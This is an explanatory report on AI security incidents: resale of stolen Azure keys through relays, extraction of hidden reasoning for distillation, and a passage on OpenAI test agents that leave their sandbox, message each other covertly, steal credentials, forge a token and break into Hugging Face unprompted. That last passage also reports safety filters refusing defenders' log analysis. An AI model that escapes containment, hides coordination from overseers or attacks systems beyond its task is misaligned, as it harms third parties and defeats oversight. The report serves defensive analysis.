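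Microsoft's announcement and its complaint differ on how Storm-2139 got its keys. In the announcement, Microsoft says members scraped them from public sources. In the complaint, it says that it does not know how they obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades information from data breaches. The complaint is probably more reliable, because Microsoft would have to prove what it says there.

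The thief could sell the key itself, but the buyer could then pass it on to others. A relay server lets the thief sell access without revealing the key:

1. The buyer's program sends a prompt to the relay, along with a password from the seller.
2. The relay checks the password and attaches a stolen key to the prompt.
3. The relay forwards the prompt to the provider.
4. The provider checks the key, runs the model and charges the key's owner.
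5. The relay passes the answer back to the buyer.

Storm-2139's relay reached Azure through a Cloudflare connection and saved copies of the images on an Amazon server in Virginia. It also logged customers' prompts, which its operators could read.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes similar services called "transfer stations". Many run on the same few open-source programs, which handle billing, choose a model for each prompt and switch between keys. If the travel agency cancels its key, the relay can use someone else's for the next prompt, and the buyer may not notice. Such software is not criminal in itself, and a LiteLLM gateway does much the same job for a company that uses its own keys.

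According to Unit 42, many buyers are developers looking for cheap access. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) adds people banned by a provider and organisations in sanctioned countries.

### Why the provider sees valid requests

A stolen key passes every check at Azure's gateway because it belongs to a paying customer. The relay's software imitates legitimate requests, so the format is also correct. Azure receives the connection from the relay, so the buyer's address doesn't appear.

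In late July 2024, Microsoft found that somebody was using customers' keys to make prohibited images, and its investigation then showed that the keys were stolen. A buyer who made only permitted requests would not have exposed the theft in this way. The three users who broke no content rules were among those Microsoft discovered later.

A provider can see when a single address sends requests with the keys of several unrelated companies, whereas the travel agency sees only its own account. This pattern justifies an investigation but doesn't prove theft, because some legitimate software companies also send requests on behalf of many clients. KBI Media's *LLMjacking Targets DeepSeek* reports that relay operators can also hide behind other addresses and change their domain names.

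The misuse continued after Microsoft discovered it. According to the complaint, it lasted more than seven weeks, from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, and ended because Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys. Microsoft does not explain the delay. It may have cancelled some keys early and found others later.

### What a stolen key costs

The best-known figures for the cost of LLMjacking come from Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. They are out of date because the models and their prices have changed.

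| Published | What Sysdig estimated | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A thief using a victim's account as heavily as possible | Over $46,000 a day |
| September 2024 | The same kind of theft with Claude 3 Opus, an expensive Anthropic model | Over $100,000 a day |
| Early 2025 | Use recorded at one relay | Nearly $50,000 in 4.5 days |

The first figure, from Sysdig's original report, is what a thief could spend if nobody noticed, and the company has since called it a worst case. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over $100,000 day* likewise presents the second as a potential cost. It also reports that thieves had started using stolen cloud credentials to switch on models that the owners had never enabled. A cloud credential can give access to many services, so even a company that doesn't use AI could get a large bill for it.

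The relay's figures are more informative because they are based on recorded use. They come to about $11,000 a day, roughly a quarter of the worst case from May 2024. The relay also used several stolen keys, so no single owner necessarily paid that much. According to Information Security Buzz, 865.59 million of the relay's more than 2 billion tokens went through Claude 3 Opus, at a cost of $38,951.55. That is exactly $45 per million tokens, so Sysdig evidently applied one average price rather than adding up actual bills. Claude 3 Opus accounted for at most 43% of the tokens but more than three quarters of the cost.

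A similar calculation shows what could happen to the travel agency. Suppose the model costs $10 per million tokens, about the average for the other models on that relay, and a buyer uses the agency's key to run a coding agent day and night. The agent sends one request a minute, each 70,000 tokens long, about the median prompt length on the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied.

70,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes = 100.8 million tokens per day

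100.8 × $10 = $1,008 per day

If the theft starts at six on Friday evening and the agency notices at nine on Monday morning, the agent will have run for 63 hours and cost $2,646. Ten buyers each running such an agent would cost $26,460 over the same weekend. The true bill could be much lower, because agents resend much of the same text and many providers discount repeated text.

About 46 of these agents would have to run on one account to reach Sysdig's figure of $46,000 a day. Together they would send 3.2 million tokens a minute, which may well exceed a small customer's rate limit. The largest losses are therefore more likely to hit companies with high limits.

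Sellers need stolen keys because they would lose money at the prices they charge if they paid for the computing. KBI Media reports that one relay charged $30 a month. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 3 million tokens, which the agent in the example would use up in 43 minutes.

### A marketplace for open servers

Thieves can also look for model servers that anyone can use without a key. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a business that appears to depend heavily on such servers. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Their honeypots (decoy servers) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

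The operation had three parts. Automated scanners searched the internet for open AI servers. Other machines then tested those servers, typically two to eight hours later, to see which models were available and how good their answers were. A marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below list price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

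A buyer at this marketplace would pay $4 to $6 for computing that costs $10 at list price. This is a smaller discount than the $30 relay offers, at least for heavy users. Since stolen computing costs the seller almost nothing, the price mostly reflects what people will pay for access that could disappear at any time.

The researchers' evidence is strongest for the scanning and testing, because their own machines recorded both. They could not see how many real servers the operation had used or how much access it had sold. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign, which was looking for servers that connect models to files and databases. The report does not make clear how many of the 35,000 sessions belonged to each campaign.

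It is also unclear how the marketplace could offer models from so many providers. Most open servers run free models, but Marr found some that forward prompts to paid services, and these could supply part of the range. Stolen keys could supply the rest, but Cohen and Fogel focus on unprotected servers and do not trace where the marketplace got its access to each provider.

### A hacking agent on a borrowed server

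*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), which Sysdig published in June, describes a different use of someone else's model. A person found an open Ollama server and used it to run an automated hacking agent. The agent identified a target's software, looked for known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and searched captured files for passwords. The person did not have to steal a key because the server did not require one.

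Clark could study the tool in detail because Sysdig had access to the server's traffic and the tool sent its full instructions with each request. The tool first ran for about eight and a half hours on 12 June, while its developer added new stages and rewrote others. It ran again two days later with those changes.

Every target was on a private network, and some were fictitious applications set up for practice. Clark therefore had no evidence of a victim other than the server's owner, and considered the developer's intentions unclear. Morin (2026), in *Security briefing*, a later summary for Sysdig, acknowledges that the tool could be for legitimate research but notes that taking the computing power is illegal either way.

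The tool also requested three commercial models that Ollama does not provide. The developer had probably built it to work with paid services and then pointed it at a free server to save money. Free access matters more for an agent than for a person using a chatbot, because an agent makes hundreds of model calls in one attack.

Clark's report is subtitled "Attackers are using stolen AI compute to build offensive agentic tools", but it documents only one tool on one server. A month earlier, Sysdig had described an agent that broke into a real company's database. That agent's model ran somewhere Sysdig could not see, so it is unknown whether the operator paid for the model or stole access to it.

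### Which defences would have worked

Restricting a key to certain network addresses is the most direct defence against relays. This causes the travel agency almost no inconvenience as long as its server keeps the same address. It doesn't work for a key inside a phone app, because the app connects from a different address every day, and it doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the server.

A spending cap works whatever address the thief uses, but once it is reached, it blocks the owner too. If the agency caps the key at $300 a month, the agent in the example will reach the cap in about seven hours. A company with several programs should give each one its own key and cap, so one stolen key doesn't stop the other programs.

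Credentials that expire quickly also limit the loss, without this side effect. If the agency's program used a token that lasted an hour, a thief with one agent could spend at most $42 before it expired, which might well happen before the thief found a buyer. Microsoft recommends such tokens for important systems and issues them through its identity service, Entra ID, but API keys are still the default for most Azure services. Customers who keep using keys are supposed to replace them regularly. Replacing them monthly is much better than never doing so, though a thief could still do a lot of damage between replacements.

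Alerts on unusual use depend on knowing what is normal. An expert quoted by MSSP Alert advises security companies to establish each client's usual activity first, because abnormal logins or a jump in consumption may be the only signs of LLMjacking. If the travel agency normally spends $2 a day, a charge of $1,008 is easy to spot. For a company that spends $50,000 a day, the same charge would be an increase of about 2%, which could be normal variation.

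Relay operators can make alerts less effective by spreading requests across many keys. The relay that Sysdig examined handled about 444 million tokens a day. Divided among 100 keys, that would be about 4.4 million tokens per key. At $10 per million tokens, each key would add $44 a day to its owner's bill, an increase that many companies would not investigate.

None of these measures protects a server without a login, so Cohen and Fogel recommend adding a login first. For chatbots that have to be open to the public, they suggest rate limits, usage caps and monitoring for odd behaviour, to make a server "less attractive than the next target". This is sensible advice for one company, but the thieves then move to another company's server.

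### Who pays

Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for controlling access to the service and for any use that breaks its terms. This suggests that a customer who leaks a key has to pay for what the thief does with it. But the clause appears under the heading "End Users", so a customer could argue that a thief is not one of its users.

In its complaint, Microsoft alleges that both it and its customers lost money. It says the defendants drained the balances of customers who had paid in advance, and it also claims the value of the services the defendants obtained. Microsoft does not say whether it refunded those customers. Unless it did, they paid for most of the stolen computing. If Microsoft paid instead, its loss was presumably smaller, because running a model likely costs it less than it charges.

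There is a fair argument for each arrangement. Only the travel agency can keep its key out of public code, and it would have less reason to be careful if the provider always refunded the bill. But the provider can compare traffic across all its customers, and it decides whether a new key starts with a spending cap and an expiry date. A bill that a large provider would hardly notice could also put a small company out of business. The provider could reasonably bear losses above a modest amount, since only it can change the defaults for everyone.

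Microsoft says the defendants used its service to generate thousands of harmful images. A refund would not help the people depicted in them. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names out of its court filings to protect them.

The complaint doesn't give a total for the financial loss. Microsoft says only that its own loss was more than $5,000, the minimum the law requires for a claim of this kind. It also asks for either its actual damages or, under copyright law, $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. The second option would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million for one claim.

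### How far the lawsuit reaches

A US court needs a legal basis for judging people in Iran or Vietnam. Microsoft argues that the court has one because the group used infrastructure in Virginia. The group used one .org and one .net address, and the companies that manage all addresses with those endings are based in Virginia. The relay's Amazon server was also there. If these connections to Virginia are not enough, Microsoft relies on a rule that lets a court count a foreign defendant's connections with the whole United States.

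The suit was most effective against the group's equipment. Microsoft filed it under seal in December 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, so the defendants had no public warning. The court then let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Such an order can be enforced without the defendants' cooperation because the companies that register and host websites are often under the court's jurisdiction.

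The seizure prompted members to discuss the case in channels that Microsoft was monitoring, and several wrote to its lawyers to blame one another. One of them described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but may have exaggerated to shift blame. Other members published the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details.

Microsoft saw the group's reaction as a sign that the suit was a powerful deterrent. But the marketplace that Cohen and Fogel found was operating a year later, so any deterrent effect on the wider trade was limited.

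The case does not seem to have produced a final judgment, so the claims against the four named people remain allegations. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no news coverage after January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the company's summary of its legal actions, reports seized domains in this case but no ruling or arrest. The summary reports prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria from two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results here.

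If the defendants do not appear, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who does not take part in the case. The same court granted it one in a botnet case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (US District Court, 2014), and ordered the company to send copies of the injunction to the domain providers. Defendants who appear but do not cooperate may also lose by default. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* describes two men who challenged the court's authority over them. The judge set aside the first default, but they lost by default after they failed to cooperate in sharing evidence.

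Collecting money is much harder. In April 2026, Spotify and several music publishers won $322 million from the online library Anna's Archive, which had not appeared in court. The court also ordered internet companies to shut down the library's websites, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026), Spotify and the publishers were unlikely to receive the money. Microsoft could expect a similar result against a defendant in Iran.

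A civil suit can't put anyone in prison or have them extradited. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the United States and other countries, but no charges appear to be public.

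## Copying a model through thousands of accounts

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign in which more than 15,000 accounts tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It blamed part of the campaign on Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of similar campaigns against Claude. These campaigns could use accounts opened for the purpose, whereas the buyers in the Storm-2139 case relied on stolen keys. Each account worked normally, and the provider did not know at first which ones were part of the same campaign.

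### Training on another model's answers

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that distillation means prompting one model to produce training data for another. Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. It sends a stronger model 100,000 programming tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When someone does it without permission, the industry calls it adversarial distillation.

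A company can also use the stronger model to grade answers, then train its own model by trial and error, rewarding the answers that score well. Anthropic says accounts linked to DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria.

A model's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, is especially useful for training. OpenAI shows users only a summary of it. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's defences, the company trained one copy of a model on full reasoning and another on summaries and final answers. The copy trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

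Someone who copies a model's weights, for instance from an open server, gets every ability of the original, including ones they haven't thought to look for, and can run the model as soon as they have enough GPUs. A distiller gets an imitation, mainly of the skills they asked about, and needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it. But distillers don't have to break into anything, and as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out, they can choose which skills to copy through their prompts.

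Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible for a model trained on coding answers, since few of those would show Claude refusing a request. Someone who stole the model's weights would also get its safety training, but could remove it with further training.

### What OpenAI reported

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators exploited a bug rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out in plain text in another (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). OpenAI has since fixed the bug, which it says also exists in other companies' models.

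OpenAI first saw a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Johnson does not say how much reasoning the operators obtained in total.

The similar prompts show that the users used the same method, but not that they worked for the same people. A trick like this can spread through a forum, and outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence for that attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

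### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes larger campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
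| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

The average hides large differences. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 exchanges for each on average.

Anthropic said the accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

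This is better evidence than OpenAI offered, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

### Why limits per account fail

All 15,000 accounts in OpenAI's case could pass authentication, but passing authentication doesn't show who controls an account or whether the same person controls thousands of others.

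Suppose a provider allows each account 50 prompts a day:

15,000 accounts × 50 prompts = 750,000 prompts per day

At that rate, a distiller would need about three weeks to match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. If the provider knew that one customer owned all the accounts and applied the limit to that customer, that many exchanges would take nearly 880 years.

Lowering the limit to 25 would double the number of accounts the distiller needs, but it would also halve what every honest customer can do. The lower limit might not have affected the July campaign, because the 4,000 users that OpenAI observed on 24 and 25 July sent an average of two matching prompts a day each, fewer than many people send in a morning.

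Per-account limits work only if accounts are hard to get. According to Johnson, security experts at Google and elsewhere say Chinese companies buy accounts by the thousand on black or grey markets. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, which made it harder to spot. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

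With better identity checks, OpenAI could have limited how much a customer extracted and permanently blocked them. The checks would not have fixed the bug itself, so a single properly identified customer could still have used the same trick.

### Checking who the customer is

A provider could ask every customer for an identity document or company registration and apply its limits to the person or company named. A distiller would then need thousands of people willing to lend their names. Some would probably do it for money, but that would make each account more expensive.

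Identity checks would take away some of honest users' privacy. The provider would hold copies of their documents, perhaps alongside their conversations, and a leak like the one from DeepSeek's open database would expose both. People without accepted documents could not sign up, and a dissident might not want a government to be able to connect their name to their questions.

Checking only heavy users would spare most people the inconvenience, but it would miss a network of accounts that each send two prompts a day. Anthropic tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these most. Students and small companies, whom these accounts are meant to help, therefore face some of the extra checks.

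### Linking accounts

A provider can look for accounts that share a payment card, use the same network or send similar prompts, instead of asking customers who they are. Anthropic has built software for this and shares technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI expanded its network monitoring and tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. 新智元 reports that OpenAI now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, often whole networks at once.

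This method can flag innocent customers. If 200 travel agencies bought the same email software, they would all send nearly identical prompts, perhaps from the same cloud provider's addresses, and an investigator would have to work out that they were separate businesses. On a service with 500 million users, even a system that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 would flag 5,000 innocent people. If it also caught all 15,000 accounts in a distillation network, a quarter of the accounts it flagged would be innocent.

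To link accounts, the provider must also analyse what customers write and keep their connection and payment data. Anthropic could trace some accounts to individual researchers, so it could presumably identify many ordinary customers in the same way.

### Regional bans

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. The ban stops a Chinese lab from openly buying a large account, but a reseller can hide where the customer is. The ban also excludes developers who have no interest in copying the model. Some of them presumably use the same resellers, and their requests help hide the distillers' traffic.

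The research group IAPS argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that companies' own defences are necessary but not enough, and calls for government intervention. OpenAI has also asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls, according to 新智元.

### Making the answers less useful

Providers can also protect a model's reasoning, which works even if they don't know who is asking. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, combines this approach with detecting coordinated accounts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

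If all 750,000 daily prompts in the earlier example were such attempts, successes would fall from 405,000 to 1,500. The real effect could be smaller, because OpenAI could test only methods that it knew about or that its attacking models came up with. Attackers can also still train on the final answers, and the defence prevents honest users from examining the full reasoning to see where an answer went wrong.

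*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing how a model chooses its words so that its reasoning becomes poor training material. On two sets of mathematics problems, models trained on the altered reasoning did significantly worse than those trained on ordinary reasoning, even when the original model was equally accurate with both. The method can reduce the original model's accuracy, so a provider has to decide how much accuracy to give up for this protection.

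### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google calls distillation of its Gemini models intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. One campaign against Gemini sent more than 100,000 requests. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" that extract American models' capabilities. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of obtaining billions of tokens from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies also said that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

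Toner describes the conduct more narrowly, as a breach of contract, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that it broke their terms of service.

Others see it as closer to normal competition. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, whose author helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, calls distillation an industry standard and says doing it through commercial APIs has always been a grey area. Ai2's Olmo models learned partly from closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered that AI companies generally distill.

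Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. *Distilling the arguments down* compares their complaints with those of authors and publishers, who object that AI companies used their work without permission to build competing products. The comparison is fair about the copying, but it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

Moonshot denies that it copied its Kimi K3 model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said on 21 July 2026 that K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, acknowledged that distillation could not have produced its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the US government's claims about the model.

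The dates partly support Moonshot. K3 came out on 17 July, a week before the surge that OpenAI reported, so most of the reasoning extracted in that campaign came too late to help train it. But Huang spoke two months before OpenAI's announcement and was defending the model, not answering questions about fake accounts. Moonshot did not respond to the later accusation, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have responded publicly to Anthropic's figures.

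Breach of contract seems the most accurate description of what the companies have reported. "Theft" suggests that someone took the model, whereas the operators received answers and, in OpenAI's case, reasoning that the company meant to hide. "Ordinary competition" leaves out the false identities and attempts to evade bans, which could also amount to fraud. A contract claim would still be hard to win because the provider would have to prove who was behind the accounts. If a reseller opened them, the accused lab could argue that it never accepted the terms.

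## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, took credentials from its servers and downloaded some of its private code. The agents were OpenAI models taking a security test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they reached it through a previously unknown flaw in the software it had given them for installing packages. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later.

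Hugging Face published its first report on 16 July, before it knew whose models had attacked it. Its second, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward. OpenAI's technical report followed in August.

### Hundreds of agents at once

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave each other messages. Roughly 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent found a working key, it posted the key for the others, and agents in separate test runs continued from there, so stopping any one agent would have made little difference.

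The agents first took over a user's application on the cloud service Modal. The application required no login, like the open servers that other attackers have used for mining and spam. The agents ran their commands from it and used it to reach Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

The table combines the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* with events from OpenAI's report.

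| Date (UTC) | Recorded actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over the Modal application |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user tokens |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents read secrets from Hugging Face's machines, then run code on them |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents enter further clusters and the company's private network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents download private code; the last recorded action is at 14:14 |

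The counts add up to 17,613 recorded actions, the total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. On 11 July the agents averaged more than five recorded actions a minute. The total is a poor measure of the damage because more than a quarter of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also leaves out any actions that Hugging Face could not recover.

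### Working tokens in a public dataset

The 14 user tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and all of them worked and gave write access. Somebody had presumably published them by accident, as people have done with many thousands of other credentials. Agents in unrelated OpenAI work had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, and once created a repository and a small application on the hub.

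Hugging Face had no check that automatically cancelled the tokens, although it was unusually well placed to run one because it both hosted the dataset and issued the tokens.

That alone might not have stopped the attack, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset. Without the stolen tokens, the agents may have needed to do little more than sign up.

### A service that trusted uploaded files

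Hugging Face automatically opens uploaded datasets, partly so that its website can show the first few rows. A pool of programs called workers does this, which requires them to interpret files written by strangers. The agents found two weaknesses in how the workers interpreted these files.

Some file formats let a dataset refer to data stored in another file. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to files on the worker's own disk. The worker opened those files and returned their contents as if they were rows of data.

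The second weakness involved a template, which is text with blanks that software fills in by evaluating short expressions. That afternoon, an agent put a command in one of these expressions, and the worker ran it. For about eleven and a half hours before that, the agents had been able to read secrets from Hugging Face's machines but had not run commands on them.

According to Forkast, Hugging Face restricted only the web addresses that a dataset could refer to. This would have stopped a dataset from sending the worker to an outside website, but a template and a reference to a file on the worker's own disk both got through.

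The workers needed two more checks, one to let a dataset refer only to its own files and one to stop templates from running commands. They also needed to be isolated from anything valuable, because nobody can foresee every dangerous feature of every file format.

### Secrets within the worker's reach

The first dataset exposed the worker's settings, among other files, and these contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. To prepare a preview, the worker needs to read a dataset and write a short extract from it. In a safer design, a separate component would fetch the dataset, pass it to the worker and collect the result. A malicious file could still take over the worker, but there would be no credentials there to steal.

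Once the agents could run code, they got more credentials from the cloud provider. A program on a cloud machine can usually request temporary credentials from an internal address, and so can an intruder who controls that program. No rule blocked the workers from that address.

Limits on these temporary credentials did help at least once. An agent tried to use a set of them to read the secrets stored in the cluster, and the cluster denied the request.

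### Credentials that opened too much

The agents also collected keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. Limiting the workers' accounts to the access they needed, a practice known as least privilege, would have prevented the agents from getting most of these keys.

One of the keys was for the company's VPN, which connects its machines in a private network. On the evening of 12 July, the agents used this key to add the hijacked Modal application to that network. This let them bypass the network restrictions protecting Hugging Face's code.

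Tailscale, which supplies the VPN, says workload identity federation, traffic records and safer default settings could have reduced the risk. With workload identity federation, a program proves its identity with a short-lived token from the cloud service that runs it, so there is no long-lasting key for an intruder to copy. Hugging Face could also have required a person to approve each new machine, although this is inconvenient for a company that starts and stops servers all day.

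### From one cluster to the next

A worker runs in a container, which is supposed to separate it from the host machine. One agent used the worker's permissions to get into a more privileged program on the same machine, then took control of the machine.

Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a worker's credential to read a secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. With that secret, it could list about 54 destinations. Early the next day, agents started their own programs in two connected clusters, one of them with access to all the files on the underlying machine. It had taken the agents under 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to controlling machines in several clusters.

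If each cluster had accepted only its own credentials, a secret stolen from one would not have worked in another. Stricter admission control would also have helped. Admission control is a set of rules that a Kubernetes cluster applies before it starts a program, and it can include a rule that blocks any program that requests control of the underlying machine.

Separate credentials create more work for the people who run the clusters, who have to issue, replace and track many more of them. A single tool that gives access to everything is more convenient, but an attacker who gains control of it can also reach everything.

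### The extent of the intrusion

Neither company could observe the whole intrusion. Hugging Face had records from its own systems and some of the agents' logs, while OpenAI had the records of its test runs.

| What happened | Extent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers that ran the agents' code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Clusters with administrator-level access | 1 | OpenAI |
| Private code repositories downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |
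| Customer datasets read | 5 | Hugging Face |
| Public models or datasets altered | No evidence of any | Hugging Face |

OpenAI describes the access as "administrator-equivalent" but also as read-only, so the agents may have been able to see everything in that cluster without being able to change it.

The names and files of the five customer datasets suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. According to the summary of Hugging Face's second report, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer records the agents read concerned searches of datasets. OpenAI's account is consistent with this and describes agents downloading a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file and copying a smaller private archive into a public dataset in encrypted pieces.

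### Can investigators rule out tampering?

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The second claim is stronger because it reports the result of a check, whereas the first could be true even if tampering had occurred and left no evidence.

Investigators can check whether a file was altered by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the hash of a copy from before the attack. Changing even one character in the file produces a different hash. Investigators can also use the hub's change history to list every change made between 9 and 13 July, then look for those made with stolen tokens or from addresses the attackers used.

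Users can check too. If the travel agency had downloaded a model in June, it could compare its copy with the one on the hub in August. Popular models have thousands of copies outside Hugging Face's control, so if an intruder replaced one, somebody could probably prove it. This check isn't possible for an obscure dataset that nobody had downloaded.

A malicious change made with a user's token is much harder to recognise because it looks like the user's own. Investigators could ask the owners of the 14 tokens to confirm every change in their accounts, but they can't do this for tokens they don't know about. A forged token can also look like a valid one in a log. The agents had stolen signing material from Hugging Face and used it to forge a token, which let them download a private file.

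Logs can also be incomplete or false, so investigators trust them more when they are sent straight to a separate system that the intruder can't reach. Hugging Face matched the agents' logs with its own records, which makes large errors in either less likely.

The count of five datasets is less certain than the finding on tampering, because investigators can tell that a file was read only by checking logs or finding copies.

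The agents also uploaded their own datasets to the hub, and OpenAI says one agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store private data, without saying whose it was. They changed the source code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories and proposed the change as a draft. Nobody merged the draft into the main code or released it, so it did not reach users.

The agents were looking for information about a test and had no obvious reason to alter other people's models, but this is weak evidence that they didn't. In OpenAI's own systems, an agent replaced a trusted container image with its own version so that a machine involved in the test might run it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did.

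Hugging Face's claim is therefore probably right for widely used models, where the evidence is best. For the rest of the hub, the only evidence is that a search found nothing.

### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the intrusion from several signals that together indicated an attack. It says it did so in the week of its first report. The agents got in early on Saturday, so they probably had most of the weekend before anyone responded. Hugging Face's listed repairs include changing its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend alerts had taken longer.

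While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal application. The logs let it reconstruct the attack action by action from the attacker's side, which victims seldom see. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, but Hugging Face deciphered most of them with the help of a language model.

### Commercial models refused to read the logs

Before using that model, Hugging Face tried sending the logs to leading commercial models through their APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

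Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The refusals left the defenders more restricted than the attackers. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure what they could do. Hugging Face had to use commercial models with their filters on. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

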